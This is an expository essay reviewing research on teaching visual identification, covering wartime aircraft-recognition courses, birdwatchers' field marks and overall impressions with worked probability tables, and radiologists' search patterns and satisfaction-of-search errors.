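Students in the two study groups were told to attend to the wings, engines, fuselage and tail (WEFT), and to anything else that would help them tell the aircraft apart. Gavurin concluded that WEFT was highly effective after all. But the study groups also had ten more minutes with the pictures than the students who saw only flashes. No group studied the pictures for those ten minutes without advice about features, so the extra time may explain much of the gain.

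The ten minutes of study probably saved time overall, whatever the reason they helped. Students who studied the aircraft side by side needed about 30 fewer trials, or roughly 237 fewer flashes, than students who saw only flashes. The study period therefore saved time if each flash took more than about two and a half seconds, including the warning, the written answer and the correction. For students who studied one aircraft at a time, the threshold is about four seconds. Gavurin didn't report how long the sessions lasted.

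His comparison of the two study groups is better controlled, because both had ten minutes and the same advice. Students who saw all eight aircraft together needed 7.3 trials, while those who saw them one at a time needed 18.3. In a memory test soon after, the first group named 15.9 of 16 pictures correctly and the second named 12.4. The students with the chart had no advice about features and no study period, yet they needed about as many trials as those who studied features one aircraft at a time. This suggests that being able to compare the aircraft helped a good deal by itself. Comparison may not account for the whole difference between the study groups, though, because the side-by-side group could also go back to a difficult aircraft, while the other group had to move on after 75 seconds.

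Comparison helped much more here than pairing similar aircraft did in the wartime classes, but the studies differed in several ways. The wartime classes introduced only two of their forty aircraft together, so most of the confusable ones were still taught apart. They also had 26 hours of lessons, enough for the students taught without pairs to catch up, and students could compare aircraft in their manuals at home. Gavurin measured the first stage of learning a small set, and he showed every aircraft only from below.

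### Guessing before hearing the answer

Students also need to practise naming aircraft and find out when they are wrong. In another wartime experiment, 280 trainees learned 20 unfamiliar foreign aircraft from slides in three rounds. In every round, half the trainees looked at each slide for five seconds while they heard the aircraft's name. The other half did this only in the first round. In the next two rounds, this second group saw each slide for two and a half seconds, wrote down a guess, and then saw the slide again for two and a half seconds while the instructor gave the name. On the final test, those who had only looked and listened named about 10 of the 20 aircraft, and those who had guessed named between 14 and 15.

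This was by far the clearest gain in Gibson's experiments on teaching methods. He attributed it to immediate correction, but the trainees who guessed had also practised recalling names, which the test required, and presumably had a few more seconds per aircraft while they wrote. Both groups saw the same slides in training and in the test, so the experiment measured how fast people learn particular pictures.

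The finding may explain why flash training had seemed to work so well. Classes that used it also spent much of their time guessing and being corrected, which early WEFT classes usually did not do, but the teachers attributed the results to the flashes.

Drills of this kind can work quickly. Kellman and Kaiser (1994) gave non-pilots one to two hours of structured practice on flying skills, though not on recognising aircraft. The non-pilots became as accurate as pilots who hadn't yet done the drills, and faster than them.

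### Two courses that combined the methods

Around 1956 Charles Sargeant, who edited a British military journal on aircraft recognition, devised a course that students could follow without a teacher. *ACP 31*, a postwar training manual for British cadets, explains how an exercise worked. The student reads some notes and studies a set of labelled "key" pictures of one aircraft, such as the Lightning, a British jet fighter. Below them are numbered "target" pictures, some of Lightnings and some of other aircraft. Starting with the easiest view, the student writes "Lightning" beside each target that matches and leaves the spaces beside the others, called strangers, blank. While working, the student keeps looking back at the key pictures and at the targets already identified. In later exercises the key pictures show two or more similar aircraft, and the student has to name every target.

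The key pictures are exemplars that stay in view, much like the chart in the New York experiment. The student has to find the useful features by comparing pictures. The strangers are there to be rejected, so a feature they share with the Lightning soon proves useless. Vicory reports that Allan found the Sargeant system better than WEFT in an experiment published in 1958. Its weakness, he adds, is that no instructor controls which features the student learns.

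The U.S. Army's STAR programme, the source of the sixteen-session course that Vicory describes, put an instructor back in charge. Before it began, independent judges sorted the sixteen aircraft into four sets by overall similarity. The course then had seven parts:

1. The instructor measured how many aircraft the trainees could already identify.
2. Trainees learned the vocabulary for describing features.
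3. They received printed silhouettes to study in their own time.
4. The instructor projected two aircraft from the same set, at the same or a similar angle and with their names, for trainees to compare aloud.
5. Trainees practised naming single pictures, with corrections. This practice covered every set taught so far, so they kept reviewing the earlier ones.
6. They took a test with no corrections, at five seconds a picture, which decided whether the class moved on to the next set.
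7. Trainees who were struggling had extra lessons. If they were confusing two or three aircraft, the instructor showed those together. If an aircraft was being mistaken for many others, the instructor showed them one at a time.

The STAR class average reached 95% by the last session. The researchers then tested these trainees and others who had taken the Army's existing course, which combined WEFT descriptions with flash drill. The test pictures were smaller and taken from unfamiliar angles. The STAR trainees identified 61% of them and the others 20%.

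This is the largest difference in any of the aircraft studies, but also the hardest to interpret, because STAR took 2.3 times as long per aircraft and differed from the older course in its comparisons, its features and its control of trainees' progress. Vicory doubted that time was the critical factor, because STAR used methods that had done well in earlier experiments, but he acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the other trainees would have caught up if given more practice. The drop from 95% to 61% shows that a class could nearly master its training pictures and still fail on more than a third of new ones.

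### Which pictures to practise on

The same research group investigated this drop in *Studies of Aircraft Recognition Training* (Whitmore, Rankin and colleagues, 1972). They taught small groups of soldiers to recognise six aircraft from different sets of angles, then tested all the groups on a wider range of approaching views.

| Views used in training | Correct on those views | Correct on other views |
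|---|---|---|
| One view (first group) | 79% | 55% |
| One view (second group) | 85% | 54% |
| Front, side and below | 82% | 55% |
| Three oblique views | 91% | 75% |
| Five views, including the three oblique ones | 89% | 81% |

The traditional views from the front, side and below prepared soldiers for new angles no better than a single view did. They also took about 260 minutes of class time to learn, compared with 110 for the three oblique views. An oblique view shows the nose, the side and part of the wings, which may be why it carried over better to new angles. The groups were small, with 10 or 11 soldiers each in the first four experiments and 16 in the fifth. The difference between three oblique views and five views could be chance, but the advantage of the oblique views over the traditional ones was statistically significant. Recognition cards and manuals have nonetheless relied on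 the traditional views since 1940.

Training on other views helped least with aircraft flying directly toward the observer, which remained difficult to recognise. Whitmore and colleagues advise including a view like this in training if it matters in the field, even though practising it may not help with anything else.

Soldiers who had learned to recognize six aircraft saw test pictures for one, three or five seconds. Shorter viewing times made a difference only for the two most similar aircraft, the Soviet fighters known to NATO as Fishbed and Fishpot. Small differences may take longer to find than large ones, so a test that allows one second per picture could make a good list of distinguishing features look worse than it is.

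### Aircraft that the course leaves out

Some military planners hoped to halve the work by teaching only friendly aircraft, so that soldiers could treat anything unfamiliar as hostile. Whitmore and colleagues taught one group of soldiers six American aircraft and another group six foreign ones. The soldiers correctly judged 86.9% of the aircraft they had studied as friendly or hostile, but only 71.5% of those they hadn't, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

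A further experiment tested whether comparisons would fix this. Three classes learned to name American aircraft. In two of them, the instructor repeatedly showed American aircraft beside similar foreign ones, in 42 different pairings. The third class compared American aircraft only with each other. In the final test, the soldiers had to name the American aircraft and call anything else hostile. The comparisons with foreign aircraft made no effective difference. All three classes got between 86% and 90% of the American aircraft right, but only between 47% and 51% of the foreign ones.

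This result shows a limit of teaching by comparison. The soldiers had seen the contrasts, but the tests during training covered only American aircraft, so they did not practise rejecting a foreign one and being corrected. Whitmore and colleagues concluded that people learn an aircraft relative to the similar ones in the set, and that every aircraft an observer may have to identify needs equal attention. Simply adding "none of these" to the end of a checklist is unlikely to be enough. The Sargeant exercises give practice in rejecting unfamiliar aircraft, although a student might still misidentify one that wasn't in the exercise.

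### Building a course around contrasts

Together, these experiments favour teaching the contrasts between classes that people confuse, then drilling on varied views with immediate correction. Instructors first need to find out which classes people confuse. STAR used judges' opinions of similarity, but an instructor with test results can instead count how often trainees give each wrong name. This also reveals confusions that experts no longer notice because they stopped making them long ago.

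For every angle that matters, the list then needs at least one visible feature that distinguishes each confusable pair. The number of tail fins separates the F-16 from the F/A-18 in most views. But directly from the side, the F/A-18's two fins overlap and can look like one, so the list needs another feature for that angle, such as the F-16's air intake under the belly. A feature that separates no confusable pair can usually be removed. When a new aircraft enters service, the author has to check the list again, because the new aircraft may share a feature that used to identify another.

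The final test should include some angles and some aircraft that never appeared in training. Without the new angles, the STAR class would have seemed 95% accurate.

Fairly direct evidence supports two parts of this rule, correcting students and showing them oblique views, but the value of putting the contrast into words is much less certain. In the experiment that came closest to isolating its effect, with equal time and drill, the gain was 1.2 slides out of 45, and the features were not chosen for contrast. The much larger gains came from courses that also gave students more time, more comparison or more practice. A better test would give two groups the same aircraft, side-by-side pictures, time and corrections, and have the instructor describe the distinguishing features to only one group.

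## Checking a first impression against field marks: birdwatching

Like the wartime aircraft instructors, birdwatchers have argued over whether to teach individual features or overall appearance. They also face two problems of their own. Some species are hundreds of times more common than others that resemble them, so an observer has to weigh what a bird looks like against how likely it is to be there. Once the bird is gone, other people can judge a claim only from the observer's account and any photographs.

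### Field marks and jizz

A *field mark* is a feature that birdwatchers use to identify a bird, usually a detail of plumage such as a bar on the wing or a ring around the eye. Roger Tory Peterson, an American author, organised his field guides around these marks, and other authors followed his system for decades.

*Jizz* is the overall impression a bird gives through its size, shape and behaviour. *Jizz and the Joy of Pattern Recognition* (Ellis, 2011) quotes an early writer who called it "character rather than characteristics" and thought it might come from a single feature, several together, or none in particular.

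Defenders of jizz point out that birders often can't see the field marks. According to a National Parks Traveler review of a guide to "birding by impression", a small bird with a thin bill that perches above a pond, makes short flights and constantly bobs its tail is probably an Eastern Phoebe. Birders can tell this without seeing its colour. The Field Museum's *Jizz and/or Gestalt* describes a similar problem in the grasslands of southern Arizona, where birders usually see several confusing sparrows only as they fly away. An ornithologist there taught people to notice tail length and where the bird lands. Savannah and Vesper Sparrows often choose a fence, while Cassin's and Botteri's usually drop back into the grass.

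The cues behind jizz are sometimes easy to put into words. *Intuitive Birdwatching* explains how its author can identify starlings seen for only a few seconds: they are small, fly in a flock, and have short tails and wings shaped like right triangles. But an expert who gives such a list afterwards may not have gone through it at the time.

A critic in The Veteran Naturalist's *Jizz birding, and all that jazz* (2006) thinks that people who cite jizz are often too inarticulate or too lazy to say what they saw. For instance, the greater yellowlegs, a wading bird, has a bill slightly longer than its head and slightly upturned, which an observer can check on a single bird. Saying that it has "a bigger beak" than the similar lesser yellowlegs doesn't help much unless the two are side by side.

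The critic accepts that people are very good at recognising familiar patterns, but says the skill fades. After a day at Hawk Mountain, a lookout for migrating hawks, the critic can tell two similar species apart at two miles. Soon after returning home, the critic finds the same birds as puzzling as ever. The critic therefore wants corroborating details from anyone who lacks an established reputation for accuracy.

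### Discovery and confirmation

Much of this disagreement disappears if observers use impressions and marks for different purposes. In *The two stages of field identification*, Sibley separates discovery, when an observer picks out a candidate, from confirmation, when the observer looks for details that eliminate the alternatives. In a flock of gulls, a dark grey back is enough to pick out a possible Lesser Black-backed Gull. The observer then checks the head streaking, bill, legs and wingtips of that bird alone, because anyone who tried to check them all on every gull would soon lose track.

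A feature used for discovery needs high sensitivity, because the observer may never look again at a bird that it rules out. It can have low specificity, because the marks checked in the confirmation stage, which do need high specificity, will remove most false candidates. For example, a white lump the size of a football is a good sign to look for when trying to find a Snowy Owl, even though many such lumps aren't owls.

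The Cornell Lab's *The 4 Keys To Bird Identification* (2023) gives beginners a similar order of steps. They first use size and shape, colour pattern, behaviour and habitat to find the right group of species, keeping in mind which birds are likely at that place and season. They then know which field marks to look for.

Birders can fail to discover a rare bird without noticing that they missed it. A birder who teaches gull workshops replied to Sibley that people who scan for obviously different birds will miss rarities that closely resemble the common ones. He tells his students to identify every bird. Sibley agreed and described a routine he learned as a child: look quickly with the naked eye, scan with binoculars, and then study each bird.

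With experience, the first impression and the check merge. Sibley notes that experts know what a bird is as soon as they perceive it, which fits the finding that they confirm a species name as fast as they confirm the word "bird". Their advice can therefore mislead. An expert who recommends looking for a smaller, darker bird means one that is smaller and darker *in just the right way*. A beginner can't judge that yet and still needs to check the identification separately.

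### A hawk that looked too big

The Field Museum article describes a mistaken first impression. From a tower above the forest near Manaus, Brazil, its author spotted a distant bird of prey on an exposed perch. The bird seemed large, had a dark back and a light breast, and sat still. Its shape also seemed right for a Slaty-backed Forest-Falcon, and the author was satisfied with that identification.

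Mario Cohn-Haft, who had studied Amazonian birds for 30 years, kept watching for about 45 minutes, partly through rain. His first photographs through a telescope were too blurry to identify the bird. When the sun returned, another photograph showed faint bars on the breast, and the observers could see that the eyes were red. The bird was a Tiny Hawk, a much smaller species.

The author's reasons for the first answer weren't independent. The author had misjudged the bird's size and writes, "I think I talked myself into shape differences". The bars and the red eyes were better evidence because neither depended on how large the bird was.

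### How much a mark proves

Even a good mark may not be enough to identify a rare bird. Suppose that a rare species makes up 1 in 200 of the birds that look roughly like it. Observers report a certain mark on 95% of the rare birds (95% sensitivity) and, by mistake, on 2% of the common ones (98% specificity). A second mark is equally good. The table shows what to expect among 20,000 birds, of which 100 are rare.

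| What the observer reports | Rare birds | Common birds | Chance that the bird is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mark | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Both marks, with independent errors | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Both marks, with errors caused by the same poor light | 90 | 199 | 31% |
| First mark present, second absent, with independent errors | 5 | 390 | 1% |

One mark gives only a 19% chance that the bird is the rare species because, as with the blood-sugar test, most of the positive reports come from the much larger group. In odds, the rare species starts at 1 to 199, and each independent mark multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. One mark brings them to about 0.24 to 1, and two to about 11 to 1.

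The evidence needed therefore depends on where the observer is. If the species made up half of the similar birds, one field mark would give a 98% chance that the identification was correct. Sibley makes the same point about Lincoln's Sparrow, which experienced birders in the Pacific Northwest identify by a buffy impression as it flies away. That impression is enough where the species is expected and an occasional error does no harm.

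The 92% figure holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that among birds of the same species, misreading one mark doesn't make the observer more likely to misread the other. Bad light breaks this condition because it can distort both marks at once.

The third row of the table assumes that the light is poor for 4% of the common birds. The observer wrongly reports each mark half the time in poor light and never in good light. Each mark still has an error rate of 2%, but the observer gets both wrong on 1% of common birds (4% × ½ × ½), compared with 0.04% if the errors were independent. The chance that the bird is rare falls from 92% to 31%. A third mark in the same light would raise it only to about 46%. If the errors in poor light always occurred together, the second mark would add nothing.

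Birdwatchers therefore do better to check marks that they would misjudge for different reasons, such as a call and leg colour, or to look again when the light changes. Expectation can also cause several errors at once, as it did in Manaus, so a second observer is more useful if they haven't heard the suggested name.

In the last row, the observer has a clear view and the second mark isn't there, so the chance falls to about 1%. An observer who records only the marks that fit would miss this evidence.

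### What experts use in a fast identification

Laboratory studies suggest that experts use details even when they answer quickly. In *The role of color in expert object recognition*, Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2014) showed 15 expert birders a species name, then a picture in natural colours, grey or the wrong colours, and asked whether the name and picture matched. The experts took an average of 1.35 seconds with natural colours and 1.48 with grey, and were about equally accurate with both.

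Natural colour helped experts even in the fastest quarter of their answers. In an easier test with common kinds of bird, such as robins and woodpeckers, it helped novices only in their slower answers. However, the researchers altered the colour of the whole bird, so the experts may have relied on either a general tint or a particular mark.

A later experiment by Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, asked bird experts and novices whether two grey pictures showed the same species. On some trials, a mask followed the viewer's gaze and hid whatever they were looking at directly. Experts and novices looked at the same parts of the bird, mostly the head. In the fastest two-fifths of answers, the mask made novices less accurate but had no clear effect on experts, who seem to have taken in more of the bird at a glance.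 In slower answers, the experts lost this advantage.

Hagen and colleagues think experts pay more attention to local details when recognition is slow. That resembles Sibley's two stages, but the evidence is modest. Each group had only 15 people, and the difference appeared only when the researchers separated fast answers from slow ones.

Jizz also includes movement, but here the laboratory evidence is weaker. In *Bird expertise does not increase motion sensitivity to bird flight motion*, Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2021) reduced films of flying birds to a few moving dots and hid them among distracting dots. The 20 experts coped with an average of 12.6 distracting dots and the 20 novices with 8.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts had a similar lead with films of people walking, so their lead probably had little to do with birds. However, the task was only to detect a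 flying bird, and experts may still use movement to tell species apart.

### Few tests of how to teach birders

No one appears to have taught field marks to one group of beginners and jizz to another, given both the same practice, and tested them on wild birds. In the closest experiments, computer-vision researchers used image-recognition models to find the parts of a photograph that distinguish two species, then showed those parts to people.

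In *SCOUT* (2020), learners studied ten pairs of photographs of two similar warblers. Those who saw only the distinguishing parts lit up later identified 95% of the test photographs, compared with 77% for those who saw the whole photographs and 60% for those who saw random parts. This result favours field marks, but it covers only one pair of species, and the learners who saw whole photographs weren't taught jizz.

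*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes a larger test with 155 pairs of species and 25 paid participants. Participants were 77% accurate this time with the highlighting method from *SCOUT*, and 81% accurate with a newer method. No group saw whole photographs, so the test can't show how much the highlighting helped.

The researchers also picked photographs in which the newer method was more likely than the older ones to highlight the same part of both birds. On these photographs, accuracy was 82% with the newer method and 63% to 64% with the older ones. The researchers chose them to exaggerate the difference, but the result suggests that learners do better when they can compare the same part of both birds, such as the wing.

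Two other experiments give limited support for pointing out field marks. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), 26 graduate students practised telling pairs of species apart. Their accuracy was 79% when they saw the distinguishing parts after each mistake and 71% when they were told only that they were wrong, but the difference could be due to chance. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), Chang, Pang and colleagues retested 2,407 cases in which people had failed to match a bird to one of five photographs. With the important parts highlighted, people corrected 53% of them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing at random. The highlights stayed visible while people answered, so this result measures immediate help rather than learning.

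Studies of field courses have instead compared teaching materials and survey methods. Thomas and Fellowes (2017), in *Effectiveness of mobile apps in teaching field-based identification skills*, gave some of their 91 students a book and the others an app. The groups identified birds about equally well, though the book users did better on unfamiliar species. *Evaluating thematic models for field course development in ornithology* (2026) compares four survey methods among 174 students in China. Students who walked fixed routes reported learning 37 more species on average, and those who studied mixed flocks reported 22. But the groups chose their own methods, and the students estimated these figures themselves.

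A proper trial might be able to do some of its testing online. *A study found effective learning of bird identification skills* (Klvanova, 2024) describes a teaching programme in which online and field test scores had a correlation of 0.74.

### Making a rare sighting reviewable

A birder watching a common species for pleasure doesn't need to check a first impression. But a reported sighting of a rare species may go to a records committee, which decides whether to accept it. If the observer reports only that the bird had the right jizz, or overall impression, the committee has to rely on the observer's reputation. The observer's confidence is a poor substitute for that reputation. For their eye-tracking experiment, Hagen and colleagues had to replace two people who had nominated themselves as experts but scored poorly on a recognition test.

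A more useful record lists the marks the observer saw, those the observer looked for and didn't find, and those that were out of view. It also gives the distance, the light and the length of the sighting, so reviewers can judge whether one problem, such as poor light, might explain several of the marks. Observers should write it before opening a field guide, because afterwards they may remember what the guide describes rather than what they saw.

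The observer proposes a name from a first impression, tests it against the field marks, and keeps a record so that other people can review the test. The marks don't have to explain how the observer first recognised the bird. An expert may name it at a glance and look for the marks afterwards, and the test is still fair as long as the expert would give up the name if the marks didn't match.

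## Making sure the whole image is inspected: search patterns in radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, often don't know whether there is anything to find, unlike a birdwatcher checking the field marks of a bird already in view. On a chest X-ray, the ribs, heart and blood vessels overlap in one flat picture and can hide a small tumour. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) puts the error rate at about a third for images that contain an abnormality, and reports that it has hardly changed in seventy years. To help students overlook less, teachers often give them a *search pattern*, a set way of moving their eyes over the image.

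### A reading order and the reasoning behind it

Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, taught medical students this order for a chest X-ray:

1. the trachea (windpipe)
2. the hila, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs
3. the pleura (the lining around the lungs), the diaphragm, and the angles where the diaphragm meets the ribs
4. the outline of the heart
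5. the lungs, zone by zone
6. the soft tissues and bones

Textbooks recommend different orders for inspecting an image, but they agree that readers should pick one and keep to it. The reasoning is that a fixed order reminds readers which areas are left, so it should increase *coverage*, the share of the image that their gaze reaches. Readers with higher coverage should then miss fewer abnormalities.

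Covering the whole image may not improve detection, because people can look straight at an abnormality and still miss it. Waite and colleagues describe three kinds of miss. In a search error, the reader's gaze never lands on the abnormality. In a recognition error, it lands there too briefly for the reader to take in the features. In a decision error, the reader looks for long enough but dismisses what is there. Researchers set the cut-off between recognition and decision errors at between half a second and one second of viewing, but this is rough because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

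A reading order directly prevents only search errors. Suppose a student looks at 85% of the abnormalities in a set of X-rays, recognises 65% of those as suspicious, and reports 85% of the ones that look suspicious. The student then reports 47% of all the abnormalities (0.85 × 0.65 × 0.85). Looking at every abnormality would raise this to 55%. Improving recognition from 65% to 80% instead would raise it to 58%.

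Those figures are invented, but recognition and decision errors are common in practice. Kok and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists spent up to five seconds looking at abnormalities they didn't report, and novices spent up to eight. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes another study, of chest X-rays, in which readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

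### Experts look at less of the image

In their first experiment, Kok and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people as they read chest X-rays. They laid a 7 × 7 grid over each image, counted the squares each person looked at, and noted the order in which the person first looked at them. To compare a person's order on two images, they found the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, then divided it by the number of squares in the longer sequence. A score of 0 means the person followed the same order both times, and a score near 1 means the two orders had little in common.

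| Group | Coverage | Difference in order between images | Viewing time | Images correctly called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 final-year students | 62.9% | 0.89 | 39.5 s | 74.6% |
| 10 trainee radiologists | 57.5% | 0.88 | 27.7 s | 85.5% |
| 9 radiologists | 49.6% | 0.85 | 18.4 s | 91.1% |

The radiologists were more systematic than the students, though a score of 0.85 is still far from a fixed route. They also looked at less of the image. Kok and colleagues explain that experts often notice a possible abnormality out of the corner of their eye and then look straight at it. This fits a study, described by Waite and colleagues, of CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices. Readers looked directly at only about 27% of the lung tissue on average, but the regions they searched contained 75% of the nodules (small round spots that may be tumours).

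The experiment can't show whether the radiologists' low coverage caused them to miss anything, because all five images in the analysis were normal. Kok and colleagues chose normal images so that abnormalities wouldn't draw people away from their usual search patterns. They found no correlation between coverage and accuracy, but the images contained no abnormalities that wider coverage could have helped anyone find.

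Experts also depart from what they were taught. Most radiologists say they use a fixed order, but earlier eye-tracking studies did not find one. Radiologists learn to compare the left lung with the right, yet in one study cited by Waite and colleagues, fewer than 4% of their eye movements did this. In another, the only reader with a repeatable pattern did not report findings that less consistent readers noticed. One reader is weak evidence, but the other results are a reason to observe how experts search before writing down their own descriptions of it.

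### Teaching students where to look

In their second experiment, Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 second-year medical students to three kinds of training. Every student watched a half-hour video about chest X-rays and eight diseases, then practised on five images and saw the correct answers. The systematic group learned the six-step order. The full-coverage group learned to divide each image into nine segments and inspect all of them, in any order. The non-systematic group learned to start with whatever caught their attention. The students then had to click on every abnormality in 22 new images, which contained 54 abnormalities in total.

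| Training | Coverage | Abnormalities found | Time per image | Average time before looking at an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-systematic | 59.7% | 47% | 47.2 s | 6.7 s |
| Systematic | 64.6% | 45% | 59.6 s | 12.0 s |
| Full coverage | 66.7% | 39% | 51.4 s | 10.6 s |

Students in the systematic group looked in a slightly more regular order but found no more abnormalities than the non-systematic group, who looked wherever they liked. The full-coverage group saw more of each image than the non-systematic group but found fewer abnormalities. Kok and colleagues suspect that dividing a chest image into squares, which ignores the anatomy, distracted these students from the task.

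Across all 64 students with usable eye-tracking data, coverage had a correlation of only 0.13 with the share of abnormalities found. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.37, so the result doesn't show that coverage is useless.

The training also raised coverage by only five to seven percentage points. If the student in the earlier example looked at 90% of the abnormalities instead of 85%, the share reported would rise from 47% to 50%, a gain too small to detect with groups of about 25 students. Students also tended to abandon the pattern when an abnormality was obvious. So the experiment is fairly good evidence against the usefulness of a single lesson in systematic viewing, but weaker evidence against the viewing order itself, since few students followed it closely.

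Systematic training gave more advanced students no advantage in finding abnormalities either. In *Teaching Systematic Viewing to Final-Year Medical Students Improves Systematicity but Not Coverage*, Van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2017) had 60 students read ten chest X-rays, take either systematic or non-systematic training, and read ten more. Both groups found more abnormalities after training. The systematic group became more systematic, but its coverage and detection improved no more than the other group's. Van Geel and colleagues suggest that teachers spend less time on viewing order and more on what diseases look like.

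### Missing the second abnormality

Systematic viewing was also meant to prevent *satisfaction of search*, the tendency to miss a further abnormality after finding one. Researchers test for it by showing radiologists the same X-ray twice, once with a simulated nodule added, and checking whether they report the original abnormality less often when the nodule is there. The name comes from a 1960s theory that readers feel satisfied with their first find and stop looking. Adamo and colleagues describe two other theories. A reader who has found one abnormality may then look for similar ones, or the first find may use up attention and memory the reader needs to find the next.

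Checklists haven't solved the problem for radiologists. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) had 20 readers use a checklist on 57 X-rays. Adding a nodule no longer made the readers worse at finding other abnormalities, but they did poorly with or without the nodule. They scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, readers who described their own search aloud had scored 0.75. The researchers suggest that describing a search fits the radiologist's own strategy, while an imposed checklist may not.

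The readers had to turn away from the image to use that checklist, which may have been part of the problem. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues therefore tested a spoken checklist with 20 radiologists in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (2016). It didn't prevent satisfaction of search. The radiologists were still more reluctant to report other abnormalities when the X-ray also contained a nodule.

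That reluctance may explain why a better search doesn't help, since telling radiologists what order to look in can't do much if they see an abnormality and decide not to report it. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues found that adding a nodule didn't change how well radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones, or how long they looked. The nodule only made them less willing to report the other abnormality.

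A newer experiment gives the original theory more support. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in pictures of forests and asked people to find them, with an average of 30 seconds per picture. Sixty people with no medical training found 58.3% of the hard faces when the picture had no other face, but only 48.1% when it also had an easy one. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% and 50.0%, respectively.

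The untrained participants often did stop early. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one (excluding the time they took to report it). Those who searched longer after finding an easy face also tended to find more of the hard ones. A reading order might help people who stop early by giving them a reason to continue. Nobody tested this in the experiment, though, and faces in a forest are only a stand-in for abnormalities in a chest.

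### Where search training has helped

Some trials of search training have had better results. In *Search Pattern Training for Improving Pulmonary Nodule Identification on Chest Radiographs*, Auffermann, Little and colleagues (2014) gave students and doctors from outside radiology 50 chest X-rays in two sets. Half of the images contained a single nodule, 10 to 20 millimetres across. One group learned a search pattern between the sets, and the other had no training. On a measure of both finding the nodule and marking the right place, the trained group improved by 0.108 and the untrained group by 0.052.

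Only the trained group's gain was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the trained group gained significantly more than the other, and the researchers' conference abstract includes no test of that difference. Waite and colleagues describe a similar trial in which trainee physician assistants also became better at finding nodules. The researchers in that trial didn't track the trainees' eyes, so it's unclear whether the training changed where they looked.

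In *Search pattern training for evaluation of central venous catheter positioning*, Auffermann, Krupinski and Tridandapani (2018) taught people to check the position of a catheter, a thin tube that doctors insert into a large vein. After training, participants were better at judging whether the catheter was in the wrong place, but no better at locating its tip. This suggests that they had learned where the tip should be rather than how to find it. The reported improvement compares performance before and after training, so practice may explain some of it.

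How a reader searches a CT scan can matter a great deal. *Drilling* means keeping the eyes on one region of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices, then moving to another region. *Scanning* means looking over a whole slice before moving to the next. In *The Effect of Teaching Search Strategies on Perceptual Performance* (2017), Van der Gijp, Vincken and colleagues had 19 trainee radiologists search for nodules first in their own way and then with each method. Half tried drilling before scanning, and the others did the reverse. Each test contained 31 nodules.

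| Method | Nodules found | False alarms | Typical scrolling time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own method | 15.3 | 12.5 | 220 s |
| Drilling | 16.3 | 7.3 | 208 s |
| Scanning | 10.7 | 5.6 | 167 s |

Drilling was much better than scanning, perhaps because it makes nodules easier to notice. Waite and colleagues explain that as the reader scrolls, a nodule suddenly appears and disappears, while the blood vessels around it seem to move. A reader who keeps their eyes still can notice the sudden change. Drilling therefore gives the reader information that a single slice doesn't contain, as well as changing the order in which they look at the image.

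But trainees taught to drill didn't find significantly more nodules than they had with their own method, probably because most of them already drilled. They did raise fewer false alarms. The instruction may have caused this, but everyone used their own method first, so they may just have become less willing to mark doubtful spots as the session went on. The clearest effect was the harm from scanning, which was unfamiliar to nearly all of them.

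Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) found in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students in the Detection* that medical students also did better with a written checklist. The checklist covers the parts of the image and, for many of them, lists common pitfalls and diagnoses that doctors often miss. Under soft tissue, for example, it lists nipple shadows, which can look like nodules. Forty students heard the same short lecture and read 18 X-rays, half of them with the checklist beside them.

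On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and students without it found 41.9%, a difference of about one abnormality for every four images. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and was one of three comparisons. There was no clear difference on the two normal images or the three with one abnormality, but with so few images the study could easily have missed a difference.

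### An order of places or a list of findings

These results may mean that beginners benefit much more from learning what to look for than from learning where to look next. The nodule trials had a single, well-defined target. Van der Gijp and colleagues point out that finding nodules takes little medical knowledge, so there is more room for a search method to help. The students who learned the six-step order had to recognise eight diseases, and learning the order didn't show them what any of those looked like. The checklist at least named possible findings. Adamo and colleagues also report that checklists can help in laboratory searches in which the single target could be any of several named things.

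This explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in their comparison groups. In the nodule trial, the untrained group learned nothing between the two sets of X-rays. In the studies by Kok, van Geel and their colleagues, every group learned about chest X-rays, and only the advice about searching differed. Van Geel's systematic group found more abnormalities after training. If the researchers had compared that group with untrained students, they might well have concluded that systematic viewing works.

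The checklist study doesn't settle the question either. Its checklist included both the places to inspect, in order, and the findings to look for. Students could consult it during the test, while those who had learned the six-step order had to rely on memory. Nobody recorded how students used the checklist. Some may have followed it from the start, and others may have looked freely and then used it to check their answers.

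Researchers could separate these effects by giving every student the same lecture and a printed list of areas, then varying whether the list also names findings and whether students must follow its order. If the explanation is right, naming the findings should help whether or not students must follow the order.

Radiologists who are looking for one disease often miss signs of another, which they call incidental findings. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) describes a way to study this in people with no medical training. Participants memorise six targets: three specific pictures and three broad categories, such as animals. The pictures stand for the disease the doctor suspects, and the categories stand for everything else that might be wrong.

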